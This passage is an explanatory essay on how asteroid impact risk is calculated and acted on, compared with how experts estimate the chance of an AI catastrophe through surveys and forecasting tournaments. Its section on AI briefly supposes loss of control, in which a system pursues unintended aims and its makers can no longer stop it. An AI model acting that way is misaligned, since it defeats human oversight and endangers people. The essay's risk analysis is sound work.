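# Asteroid defense and AI risk: what made one easy to act on and how far the other differs

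## How asteroid defense began, and why it is compared with AI risk

Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that might strike the Earth, calculating the odds that each will hit, and preparing either to push it off course or to limit the harm. Governments built most of it in a single generation. In 1992 NASA, the United States space agency, proposed a search for the largest dangerous objects. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit enough for telescopes on the ground to measure. Governments acted even though the hazard is rare and has never destroyed a modern city. Both people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and people who think that worry is foolish use asteroids to make their case.

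### What is out there

Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. NASA's *Planetary Defense Strategy and Action Plan* (2023) defines them as those that come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most asteroids stay well outside that limit, in the belt between Mars and Jupiter. The European Space Agency (ESA) had counted 41,075 near-Earth asteroids and 124 near-Earth comets as of its NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter March 2026*.

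The danger from an asteroid depends mostly on its size. The energy of an impact is proportional to the object's mass, which grows with the cube of its diameter, so an asteroid ten times as wide carries about a thousand times the energy at the same speed. Astronomers therefore sort NEOs by diameter. Four sizes are enough to follow the history.

An object about 50 meters across can destroy a city. The best evidence comes from Tunguska, in Siberia, where an object exploded up to 10 kilometers above the ground on 30 June 1908. ESA, in *Asteroid Day & eight other key dates in asteroid history* (2026), puts the blast at 3 to 5 megatons and the area of toppled forest at 2,200 square kilometers. Few people lived there, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that the same airburst over New York might have killed hundreds of thousands. The object may have been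 only a few tens of meters wide.

In 2003, a team of scientists working for NASA settled on 140 meters as the size at which an asteroid impact could damage a region badly enough to cause economic and social upheaval across a whole country. NASA had chosen a size of around 1 kilometer for its first search goal because it wanted to find every object big enough to cause a global catastrophe, as Physics Today explains in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*. People far from the crater would suffer mainly through the climate. The Astronomy Cafe's *What would happen if a large object hit the Earth?*, an astronomer's educational page that is only a rough guide, lists severe climate effects for an object of 1.7 kilometers. An object of about 10 kilometers can cause a mass extinction, and an impact of that size remains the most likely explanation for the end of the dinosaurs some 65 million years ago,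 according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025).

Large impacts are also much rarer. The table below gives NASA's 2023 estimates of how many such objects exist and of survey completeness, the share astronomers have already found. The average intervals between impacts come from Mehta and Stahl (2022), *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, for the smallest and largest classes, and from BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats* for the two middle classes.

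| Diameter | Expected harm | Average interval between impacts | Estimated number | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 m | Loss of a city | As little as 1,000 years | 230,000 or more | Under 8% |
| About 140 m | Devastation of a region | 25,000 years | 25,000 | Under 50% |
| About 1 km | Worldwide effects | 500,000 years | 1,000 | About 95% |
| About 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | Included in the 1 km class | Included in the 1 km class |

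The most likely disaster in the table is the one the search has covered least. Astronomers searched for the largest objects first, partly because those could do the most harm and partly because they reflect the most light, which makes them the easiest to see.

### From the dinosaurs to Dimorphos

Some nineteenth-century astronomers called asteroids the vermin of the sky because they left trails across their photographs. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) recounts how scientists largely ignored asteroids until the late twentieth century. The first major systematic search for near-Earth objects began only in 1973, when Eleanor Helin and Gene Shoemaker of the California Institute of Technology started photographing the sky from Mount Palomar. By the time the project ended in the mid-1990s, it had mapped the orbits of 65 of these objects.

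Most of the dates after that come from NASA's strategy and from *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by three NASA officials, Landis, Johnson and Fast.

- 1980: Alvarez and colleagues propose in the journal *Science* that an object from space caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs.
- 1992: NASA's Spaceguard Survey Report recommends finding 90 percent of NEOs 1 kilometer across or larger.
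- 1994: Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strikes Jupiter in July.
- 1998: NASA adopts the Spaceguard goal, with ten years to meet it. It gets there at the end of 2010.
- 2005: Congress orders NASA to find 90 percent of NEOs 140 meters or larger by 2020.
- 2013: An asteroid about 20 meters wide, which nobody had seen coming, explodes over Chelyabinsk in Russia. Flying glass injures about 1,500 people.
- 2022: NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashes a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortens its orbit by about 33 minutes.
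- 2026: In November ESA presents the first findings from its Hera spacecraft, which has reached Dimorphos and photographed the crater, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

Arthur C. Clarke coined the word "Spaceguard" in his early-1970s novel *Rendezvous with Rama* as the name of a program to watch for incoming objects. In the novel, governments set up the program only after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. NASA's scientists borrowed the name for a search that was meant to start before any such disaster, and did. Landis and colleagues note that people now apply the word loosely to all work on detecting near-Earth objects, but the 1998 goal covered only those 1 kilometer or larger.

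### Why anyone compares this with AI

In this comparison, an AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by advanced AI that kills a large share of humanity or ends its prospects. It could result from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a weapon of mass destruction, or from loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers never intended and they can no longer stop it. Lost jobs, biased software and fake videos are real harms of AI, but they fall outside this definition.

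Astronomers agree that large asteroids hit planets, but experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is at all likely. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI scientists, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within about a week Andrew Ng, a well-known computer scientist, replied in *Existential Risk?* that he respected many of the signatories but did not understand their fear. He asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

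The best-known use of asteroids in this debate comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asks the reader to suppose that astronomers have discovered a large inbound asteroid, and that half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. One would expect humanity to try urgently to deflect it. He writes that a 2022 survey found half of AI researchers giving AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, yet the response has been "denial, mockery, and resignation". His concern is superintelligence, which he defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level. He argues that such a system could drive humans extinct without hating them. His example is the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct because they were cleverer than the rhinos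 and wanted their habitat and horns for other purposes.

Tegmark then restates common replies to this worry as things a person might say about the asteroid. "It won't hit us for a long time" stands for Ng's older joke that fearing AI is like fearing overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark answers that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had cut his estimate of the time to general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" stands for the reply that superintelligence would bring great wealth. Tegmark grants that it could, provided its goals match ours.

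This argument works well as a demand for consistency, because it is hard to justify ignoring one of two dangers that really carry the same odds of the same outcome. But the odds may not be comparable. Astronomers would calculate a 10 percent chance of impact from the asteroid's measured path and revise it after more nights of observation, while AI researchers answering a survey have no such measurements. The argument is weaker still as a forecast of what people do about asteroids, because no government has ever faced a large inbound one. The essay takes its title from *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire in which the deflection plan loses out to lobbyists and celebrity gossip, so even Tegmark's comparison case is partly about a failure to act.

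Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future), uses asteroids as a benchmark, writing in *The Precipice* that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets". *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, quotes this verdict along with Ord's caveat that a method for pushing asteroids away from the Earth would also make it possible to push them towards it. The analysis concludes that the danger of misuse is small, since missing the Earth is far easier than hitting it and a would-be attacker has cheaper weapons. Ord's praise is relative, so asteroids can be the best-handled existential risk and still be handled rather poorly.

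The economist Judith Chevalier uses what governments have spent on asteroid defense to predict what they will spend on AI risk. A book reviewer in The Spectator uses the comparison in the opposite direction from Tegmark, suggesting that AI "doomerism" is probably one more apocalyptic cult and giving an asteroid strike as an example of a much more dangerous threat in the real world. Part of the reason asteroids appear in both arguments is probably that "asteroid" can stand for a danger everybody accepts or for one that somebody is already dealing with, and writers move between the two without saying so.

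### Four features, and an incomplete success

Four features of the asteroid threat might explain why governments acted on it, and AI risk may lack some or all of them.

Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact. Once they have tracked an object for long enough, they can tell whether and when it will come near the Earth. For objects they have not found, they can estimate how many there are and how often one should hit.

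The search was cheap, at least at first. NASA had no money for a new network of telescopes in 1998, so it refurbished old ones that were little used, and these were good enough to find the largest objects.

No industry makes money by steering asteroids towards the Earth, and nobody lobbies to let them hit. Tegmark's example of people who wanted an asteroid to land comes from a film.

Asteroid defense had a visible warning in 1994, when Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and people could see a large impact on a planet without anyone being hurt. NASA credits the event with raising public awareness and encouraging Congress to back the Spaceguard goal.

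One success cannot show that asteroid defense worked because of all four of these, since any one of them might have been enough, or none. The program's several failures are more useful evidence. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. By September 2024 it had found about 44 percent, according to the subcommittee chairman at a May 2025 House hearing covered by Inside Outer Space, a space news site. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that funding constraints had delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028, while the estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, the Washington Times (2026) reports. The office has also warned that a lack of staff, structure and resources could keep the agency from its long-term goals. These problems arose despite public support.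 In a 2019 Pew Research Center poll, 62 percent of Americans ranked planetary defense among NASA's top priorities, second only to climate research.

Three of the four features held for the 140-meter objects as they had for the large ones. Astronomers could calculate the odds, no industry opposed the search, and the public had seen an impact on Jupiter and later saw the Chelyabinsk explosion. But the search was no longer cheap, because the smaller objects are about 25 times as numerous and much fainter. This suggests that low cost had mattered most. The stakes had also fallen, though, from a global catastrophe to a regional one, which a lawmaker could reasonably have cared less about.

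## How the chance of an asteroid impact is calculated

The chance of an asteroid impact can mean either of two numbers. One is the background rate, which is how often objects of a given size hit the Earth on average, including objects nobody has found yet. The other is the chance that a particular asteroid astronomers are already tracking will hit on a particular date. The case for the Spaceguard search rested on the background rate. The asteroid 2024 YR4, a possible "city killer", caused alarm in early 2025 because its own chance of hitting the Earth rose for some weeks, before falling to zero.

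### How often objects of each size hit

People have recorded too few large impacts to calculate their rate directly, so scientists estimate it from several kinds of evidence that cover different sizes. The Moon provides the longest record because its craters last for billions of years, while water and the movement of the continents have erased most of the Earth's. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, took their rates mainly from craters on the dark lunar plains, which accumulated over the past 3 billion years. The weakness of this method is that scientists have to infer the size of each rock from the size of its crater.

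Small objects explode in the atmosphere every year, and satellites and low-frequency sound sensors detect the blasts. The largest in a typical year is about 4 meters wide and releases about 5 kilotons of energy, according to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), which recommended the 140-meter goal.

Telescopes supply most of the evidence for the sizes in between. Astronomers take the number of asteroids a survey has found, correct it for those the survey missed, and multiply by the chance that an average near-Earth asteroid hits the Earth in a given year, which is about 1.6 in a billion. The 2003 study's formula gives 942 asteroids larger than 1 kilometer, and 942 times 1.6 billionths is about 1.5 impacts per million years, or one every 660,000 years. Elsewhere, the study rounds this to one every half a million years. The National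 Research Council's report *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives one every 700,000 years.

NASA's 2003 team found that the various estimates fell close to a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. That let the team describe the whole population with one formula, in which N is the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometers:

N = 942 × D^(−2.354)

The number of objects grows about fivefold each time the diameter halves. Multiplying this size-frequency curve by the yearly chance that any one object hits Earth gives the expected number of impacts per year at each size.

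The straight line was too simple. At 140 meters it gives about 96,000 objects, nearly four times NASA's current estimate of 25,000. Alan Harris, an asteroid scientist on the 2003 team, later found a dip in the curve between about 100 meters and 1 kilometer, and the National Research Council reported that impacts by objects of 50 to 500 meters might be two or three times rarer than the team had thought. Estimates for the largest objects have changed less. Before 2000, astronomers usually assumed there were about 2,000 asteroids wider than 1 kilometer, and they now think there are about 1,000.

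The energy of an impact is half the object's mass times the square of its speed. A round rock 1 kilometer across, with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic meter, has a volume of about 524 million cubic meters and a mass of about 1.6 trillion kilograms. At 20 kilometers per second, its energy is about 3.1 × 10^20 joules. One megaton of TNT is 4.2 × 10^15 joules, so the impact energy is about 75,000 megatons, or about 1,500 times that of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. NASA's 2003 team assumed a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic meter, which gives 62,500 megatons for a rock of the same size and speed. Speed matters more than density, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

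### From a rate to a yearly risk of death

An impact below a certain energy kills people reached by the blast or the waves it raises. Above that energy, fine dust in the stratosphere would dim the Sun worldwide for months, and most of the victims would starve. Morrison and colleagues estimated that a temperature drop of a few degrees over many months would cause mass starvation, since few countries store a year's supply of food.

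The scientists who proposed Spaceguard needed to say how big an asteroid would have to be to do this. Their report, Morrison's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), has a chapter on the subject, *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*. It defines a global catastrophe by several effects, any one of which is enough. They include the loss of most of the world's food crops for a year and the death of more than a quarter of the world's population. The chapter places the threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 5 kilometers, perhaps near 2 kilometers, and adopts one such impact every 500,000 years for the purpose of discussion. The risk to any one person then follows in a single step:

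1/500,000 (chance of the impact in a year) × 1/4 (chance of dying in it) = 1/2,000,000

A person's chance of dying from an asteroid impact is about 1 in 27,000 over a life of 75 years. With the 1992 world population of about 5.5 billion, that comes to an average of about 2,700 deaths a year. But almost every year would have no deaths, and one year in 500,000 would have more than a billion. The 1992 scientists warned that yearly deaths are an artificial measure for something so rare.

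The same calculation gives a lower risk for smaller impacts, which is why astronomers began with large objects. The 1992 chapter assumed that an explosion like the one at Tunguska happens every 300 years and devastates 5,000 square kilometers, about 1/100,000 of the Earth's surface. Multiplying the yearly chance of an explosion by that fraction gives each person a yearly risk of 1 in 30 million, one-fifteenth of the risk from a global catastrophe. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* assumes rarer and smaller explosions and gets 1 in 500 million, so the gap may be much wider.

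Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who had worked on these estimates, brought them to a larger audience in *Nature* in 1994. They set the threshold at 1.5 kilometers. In a later summary, *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, Chapman puts the chance of an impact that large at about 1 in several hundred thousand per year and says it might kill a quarter of humanity. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die from an impact as in an aeroplane crash, and rated the impact threat well above that from terrorist bombs, fireworks accidents or grizzly bears.

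The arithmetic behind such comparisons is sound, but it cannot settle how to weigh a billion deaths at once against the same number spread over hundreds of thousands of years. It counts them equally, which is reasonable for someone asking how likely they are to die. A government might reasonably give the single disaster more weight, because civilization might not recover from it, or less, because it will almost certainly not happen during any given term of office.

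NASA's 2003 team replaced the single threshold with a scale. It assumed that an asteroid of about 1.6 kilometers would kill 10 percent of the world's population through its effects on the climate, and added 10 percentage points each time the asteroid's mass doubled. An asteroid of about 2 kilometers has roughly twice the mass, so it would kill 20 percent of 6 billion people, or 1.2 billion. The team expected one impact of that size every 5.6 million years, which averages a little over 210 deaths a year. Adding up all the sizes gave an estimated risk of about 1,000 deaths a year before anyone had searched for asteroids. To allow for doubt about the climate effects, the team moved its scale up and down by a factor of four in impact energy and got a range of 322 to 3,065 deaths a year.

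These figures fell as astronomers found the asteroids. By 2004 they had found well over half of those larger than 1 kilometer, which they then estimated to number about 1,100 (Chapman 2004, *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*).

| Estimate | State of the search | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Spaceguard report, global catastrophes only | Barely begun | About 2,700 |
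| NASA 2003, global effects only | Before any search | About 1,000 (322–3,065) |
| NASA 2003, all impacts | Forecast for 2008 | About 300 (81–1,105), including people in the path of tsunamis |
| National Research Council 2010, all impacts | 85% of objects over 1 km found | 91 |

Looking for asteroids makes people safer without changing the asteroids' paths. The National Research Council compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street. Leaving aside small forces other than gravity, every asteroid either will or will not hit the Earth in the next century, and the background rate reflects ignorance about which ones will. By 2010 astronomers had found 85 percent of the large asteroids and shown that none of them would hit within a century, so only the undiscovered 15 percent still counted towards the risk. If one of the asteroids they found had been on course to hit the Earth, the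 expected deaths would have risen sharply instead.

Better searching does not explain the whole decline in the table. More than half of the 300 deaths in NASA's forecast for 2008 came from counting people in areas that a tsunami would flood. The 2003 team expected most of them to escape and perhaps a tenth to die, and used the number as a stand-in for property damage. The later figure of 91 uses a lower estimate of tsunami deaths and includes the dip in the size-frequency curve. The fall from about 1,000 to 91 therefore comes mostly from the search, but much of the difference between 300 and 91 comes from changes in the model.

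Astronomers have now found about 95 percent of large asteroids, up from about 85 percent in 2010. Those still undiscovered in 2010 accounted for roughly half of the 91 deaths, so cutting the undiscovered share from 15 to 5 percent would lower the total to about 60, if nothing else in the model changed.

### The chance that one known asteroid will hit

The calculation for a single asteroid starts with a series of telescope images, each of which shows the asteroid's direction at a certain moment but not its distance. An orbit takes six numbers to describe, three for the asteroid's position at a given time and three for its velocity. A computer adjusts these numbers, allowing for the gravity of the Sun and planets, until the predicted directions match the observed ones as closely as possible.

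Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the images almost equally well. Astronomers run these orbits forward to the date when the asteroid comes near the Earth. A small difference in speed makes the asteroid reach the crossing point early or late, and this difference in timing grows over the years, so the possible positions spread out into a long, thin region along the path. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that the Earth covers. NASA's January 2025 plot for 2024 YR4, reproduced in Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), shows the region running across the Earth.

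Suppose the region is 1,270,000 kilometers long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so the chance of an impact is 1 percent. New observations shrink the region to a third of its length. If the Earth is still inside, it takes up three times as large a share of the region, and the chance rises to 3 percent. If the Earth is outside, the chance falls to zero. The table shows 100 imaginary asteroids that all start with a 1 percent chance of impact.

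| Length of the region | Chance of impact if the Earth is still inside | Asteroids for which it is still inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1,270,000 km | 1% | 100 |
| 423,000 km | 3% | 33 |
| 127,000 km | 10% | 10 |
| Under 12,700 km | 100% | 1 |

The estimated chance of impact for an asteroid that will miss can therefore rise several times before it drops to zero, and until then its record looks the same as that of an asteroid that will hit. A rise doesn't mean that the earlier estimate was wrong or that the chance will keep rising. At the first step, the chance triples for one asteroid in three and falls to zero for the other two, so the average stays at 1 percent. In a real region, the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle than near the ends, so the chance can also decline gradually as the Earth's position in the region moves towards the edge.

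The NASA-funded ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 in late 2024. Its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025, which led the international network that handles such cases to issue its first formal warning two days later. The chance peaked at 3.1 percent in February. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* (2026) calls these the highest odds ever for a possible asteroid collision, but that is true only of objects big enough to do serious damage. Astronomers spotted 2008 TC3, which was 2 to 5 meters wide, on 6 October 2008 and followed it for the 19 hours before it broke up over Sudan, so the region of its possible positions closed in on the Earth.

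Further observations soon ruled out any risk to Earth from 2024 YR4, but the Moon was still inside the region the asteroid might pass through. EarthSky reported that the chance of a lunar impact rose from 3.8 percent in April 2025 to 4.3 percent in June, after the James Webb Space Telescope had observed the asteroid again. By then it was fading from view, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, an international team worked out that Webb might be able to see it during two short periods in February 2026. The telescope observed it on 18 and 26 February, in some of the faintest observations of an asteroid ever made. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometers from the Moon's surface. The agency pointed out that the asteroid's path had not changed, and that astronomers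 now knew it more precisely.

Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the February data rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century. The paper also describes the Yarkovsky effect, a force that limits forecasts much further ahead. A rotating asteroid absorbs sunlight and gives off the heat in a slightly different direction, which gently pushes it off course. Astronomers may be able to measure this effect for 2024 YR4 at a later approach.

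Pushing an asteroid aside takes years or decades of preparation, so a government might have to begin while the asteroid still has a high chance of missing Earth. The National Research Council describes a simulation in which officials start preparing once the chance of impact reaches 50 percent. Most of the objects of 140 meters or larger that were going to hit Earth reached that level at least a decade before impact. Of the objects over 50 meters that were going to hit within 50 years, more than 10 percent hit before anyone had found them.

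### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to describe how worrying an asteroid is. Both combine the chance of an impact with its energy. The Torino scale, adopted in 1999, is for the public and uses whole numbers from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that poses no unusual danger |
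| 2–4 | Deserves astronomers' attention. A 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area, and a 4 the same chance of regional devastation |
| 5–7 | A serious but still uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6 and 7) devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

2024 YR4 reached 3 on the Torino scale when its estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent. Only Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 meters wide, has ever rated higher. It reached 4 in December 2004, when it briefly seemed to have a chance of hitting Earth in 2029. New observations soon ruled out that impact too.

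The Palermo scale is for specialists. It compares the chance of the predicted impact, P, with the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit before then. If T is the number of years until the possible impact and E its energy in megatons, then:

Palermo rating = log10 [P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here f is the yearly background rate. A rating of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and each increase of 1 means ten times the threat. Astronomers see no cause for concern below −2, and they keep watching asteroids rated between −2 and 0.

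Live Science compares the energy of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 to that of 500 Hiroshima bombs, or about 7.5 megatons. For that energy, the formula gives a background rate of about 0.006 impacts a year, or a 4.7 percent chance over the 7.9 years from February 2025 to December 2032. The asteroid's estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1 percent, about two-thirds of the background chance, which gives a rating of about −0.18. The negative rating means that even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was slightly less likely to hit than some unknown object of the same power.

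That conclusion depends heavily on the background formula, which gives one impact of 10 megatons or more every 210 years. The National Research Council's table gives one every 2,000 years. At that rate, the peak chance for 2024 YR4 would have been about eight times the background, and the rating would have been about +0.9, well into the range that calls for concern. The impact probability would not change, because it is calculated from the orbit alone.

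### Where the numbers are soft

Scientists can estimate the rate of large impacts to within about a factor of two, and a few more weeks or years of observation will usually show whether a known asteroid will hit Earth. Their estimates of the harm are less certain. Boslough (2019), writing about uncertainty near the catastrophe threshold, similarly argues that in a cost-benefit analysis, the costs of telescopes and research are fairly easy to estimate, while the losses they would prevent are much harder to estimate.

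The threshold is the least certain of these estimates. Morrison and colleagues' best estimate was 500,000 megatons, but they thought it could be ten times higher or lower, which means an asteroid between just under 1 and just under 4 kilometers wide. Nobody can test the estimate, and computer models of the dust only partly make up for that. According to the National Research Council, there may be no sharp threshold, because the effects would depend on the season and on whether the asteroid hit land, sea or ice.

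The number of deaths in an impact winter, the months of cold and darkness after a large impact, is even less certain. It depends on how much food countries had stored, whether they shared it, and whether trade and government kept working, none of which can be calculated from physics. The 1992 calculation assumed that a quarter of humanity would die because that was the scientists' definition of a global catastrophe, and they could as easily have chosen a tenth or a half. NASA's later scale, which rises in even steps of 10 percentage points, is also an assumption. The familiar figure of 1 in 2 million is therefore a fairly good estimate of how often the impact happens, multiplied by a guess about how many people would die. The original search would still have been justified unless that guess was far too high, because even the low end of NASA's 2003 estimate of the risk from global effects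 before any search was more than 300 deaths a year.

The risk from smaller impacts is uncertain. Some estimates put the energy released at Tunguska at 10 to 20 megatons, and others at 3 to 5. If the lower estimates are right, smaller and more common objects can flatten a forest or a city, and such impacts happen every few hundred years instead of every 2,000. Scientists also disagree about the danger of tsunamis from ocean impacts, since the waves might break on the shallow seabed far from shore and do little harm.

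Searching barely reduces the danger from long-period comets. They take more than 200 years to go around the Sun, and most have never been observed near the Earth, so astronomers cannot list them in advance. Astronomers would probably have months of warning, or a few years at most. Estimates of the comets' share of the impact threat have varied widely. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic thought it was probably less than 25 percent of the asteroid rate at the same energy, and another estimate put it at 11 percent. NASA's 2003 team checked these figures against close approaches between 1900 and 2002. It counted 155 asteroids and two long-period comets that had come closer to the Earth than a tenth of the distance to the Sun, and settled on about 1 percent.

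The team calculated the risk from comets at about 10 deaths a year, which was negligible next to 1,000 from asteroids. Finding asteroids has reduced the asteroid risk but not the comet risk, which is now perhaps a sixth as large as the asteroid risk that remains. Comets may also account for most impacts big enough to cause a mass extinction, because large asteroids are so scarce.

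## How the chance of an AI catastrophe is estimated

Every published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgment. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because they can count old craters and use the equations of gravity to predict an asteroid's path. AI researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes to count and no equations that predict how today's systems will develop. Research groups collect judgments through surveys and forecasting tournaments, and some prominent scientists announce their own.

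### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI scientists four times since 2016. It collected answers for the newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and used 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In its general question, the group asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

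The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023, when the mean was already 16.2 percent. Opinion probably changed less than the median did, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Estimates can depend far more on who is asked than on a year of AI progress. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question before it began. Their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure for 2023.

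AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach at its chosen venues, which avoids the worst of this problem, but most of them did not reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, summarized the 2023 round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader commenting on the summary suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI had never opened the survey. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed campaigners probably did not produce the result.

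In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question, and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance. That is about 760 people, or 4 percent of those invited. The rest gave a lower number or none, and the survey does not show what those who gave none think. But several hundred publishing researchers clearly do worry about extinction, which is enough to support AI Impacts' more modest claim that people were wrong to say nobody who works in AI does.

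Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups one of three versions of the extinction question. One version covers only the next 100 years, and another covers only disasters caused by human inability to control AI. Each describes part of what the general question covers, so neither can be more likely than the whole. Yet in 2023 one of the narrower versions had a median of 10 percent, while the general one had a median of 5 percent. Wording also affects predicted dates. In the newest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the even chance that every occupation could be automated at 2098. In an experiment that AI Impacts cites, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction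 probabilities almost a million times lower than others did. AI Impacts points out that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 percent than 5.

The question also combines human extinction with another outcome. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the probability its respondents put on literal extinction, and thinks the share may be small. Respondents can also give disaster a 10 percent chance and still be optimistic overall. Grace and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68 percent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that almost half of that group still gave at least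 a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament gives people more time than a survey does, and a reason to be careful. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

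*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the cause of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting together. The typical worried participant started with a 25 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and finished with 20 percent. The typical skeptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain why the gap persisted. Both groups also thought there was around a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100.

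Skeptics and the worried group disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, and about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Their estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. For the next thousand years, and including outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, skeptics gave a 30 percent chance and the worried group gave 40 percent.

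The two groups' forecasting records so far do not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done equally well overall on the 38 near-term tournament questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it questions every few weeks or months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant by 2030, and a 10 percent chance if AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

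Experts and superforecasters look much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Superforecasters evidently think AI is dangerous, but doubt that its accidents and attacks will become large enough to threaten the whole human species.

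### The same 10 percent

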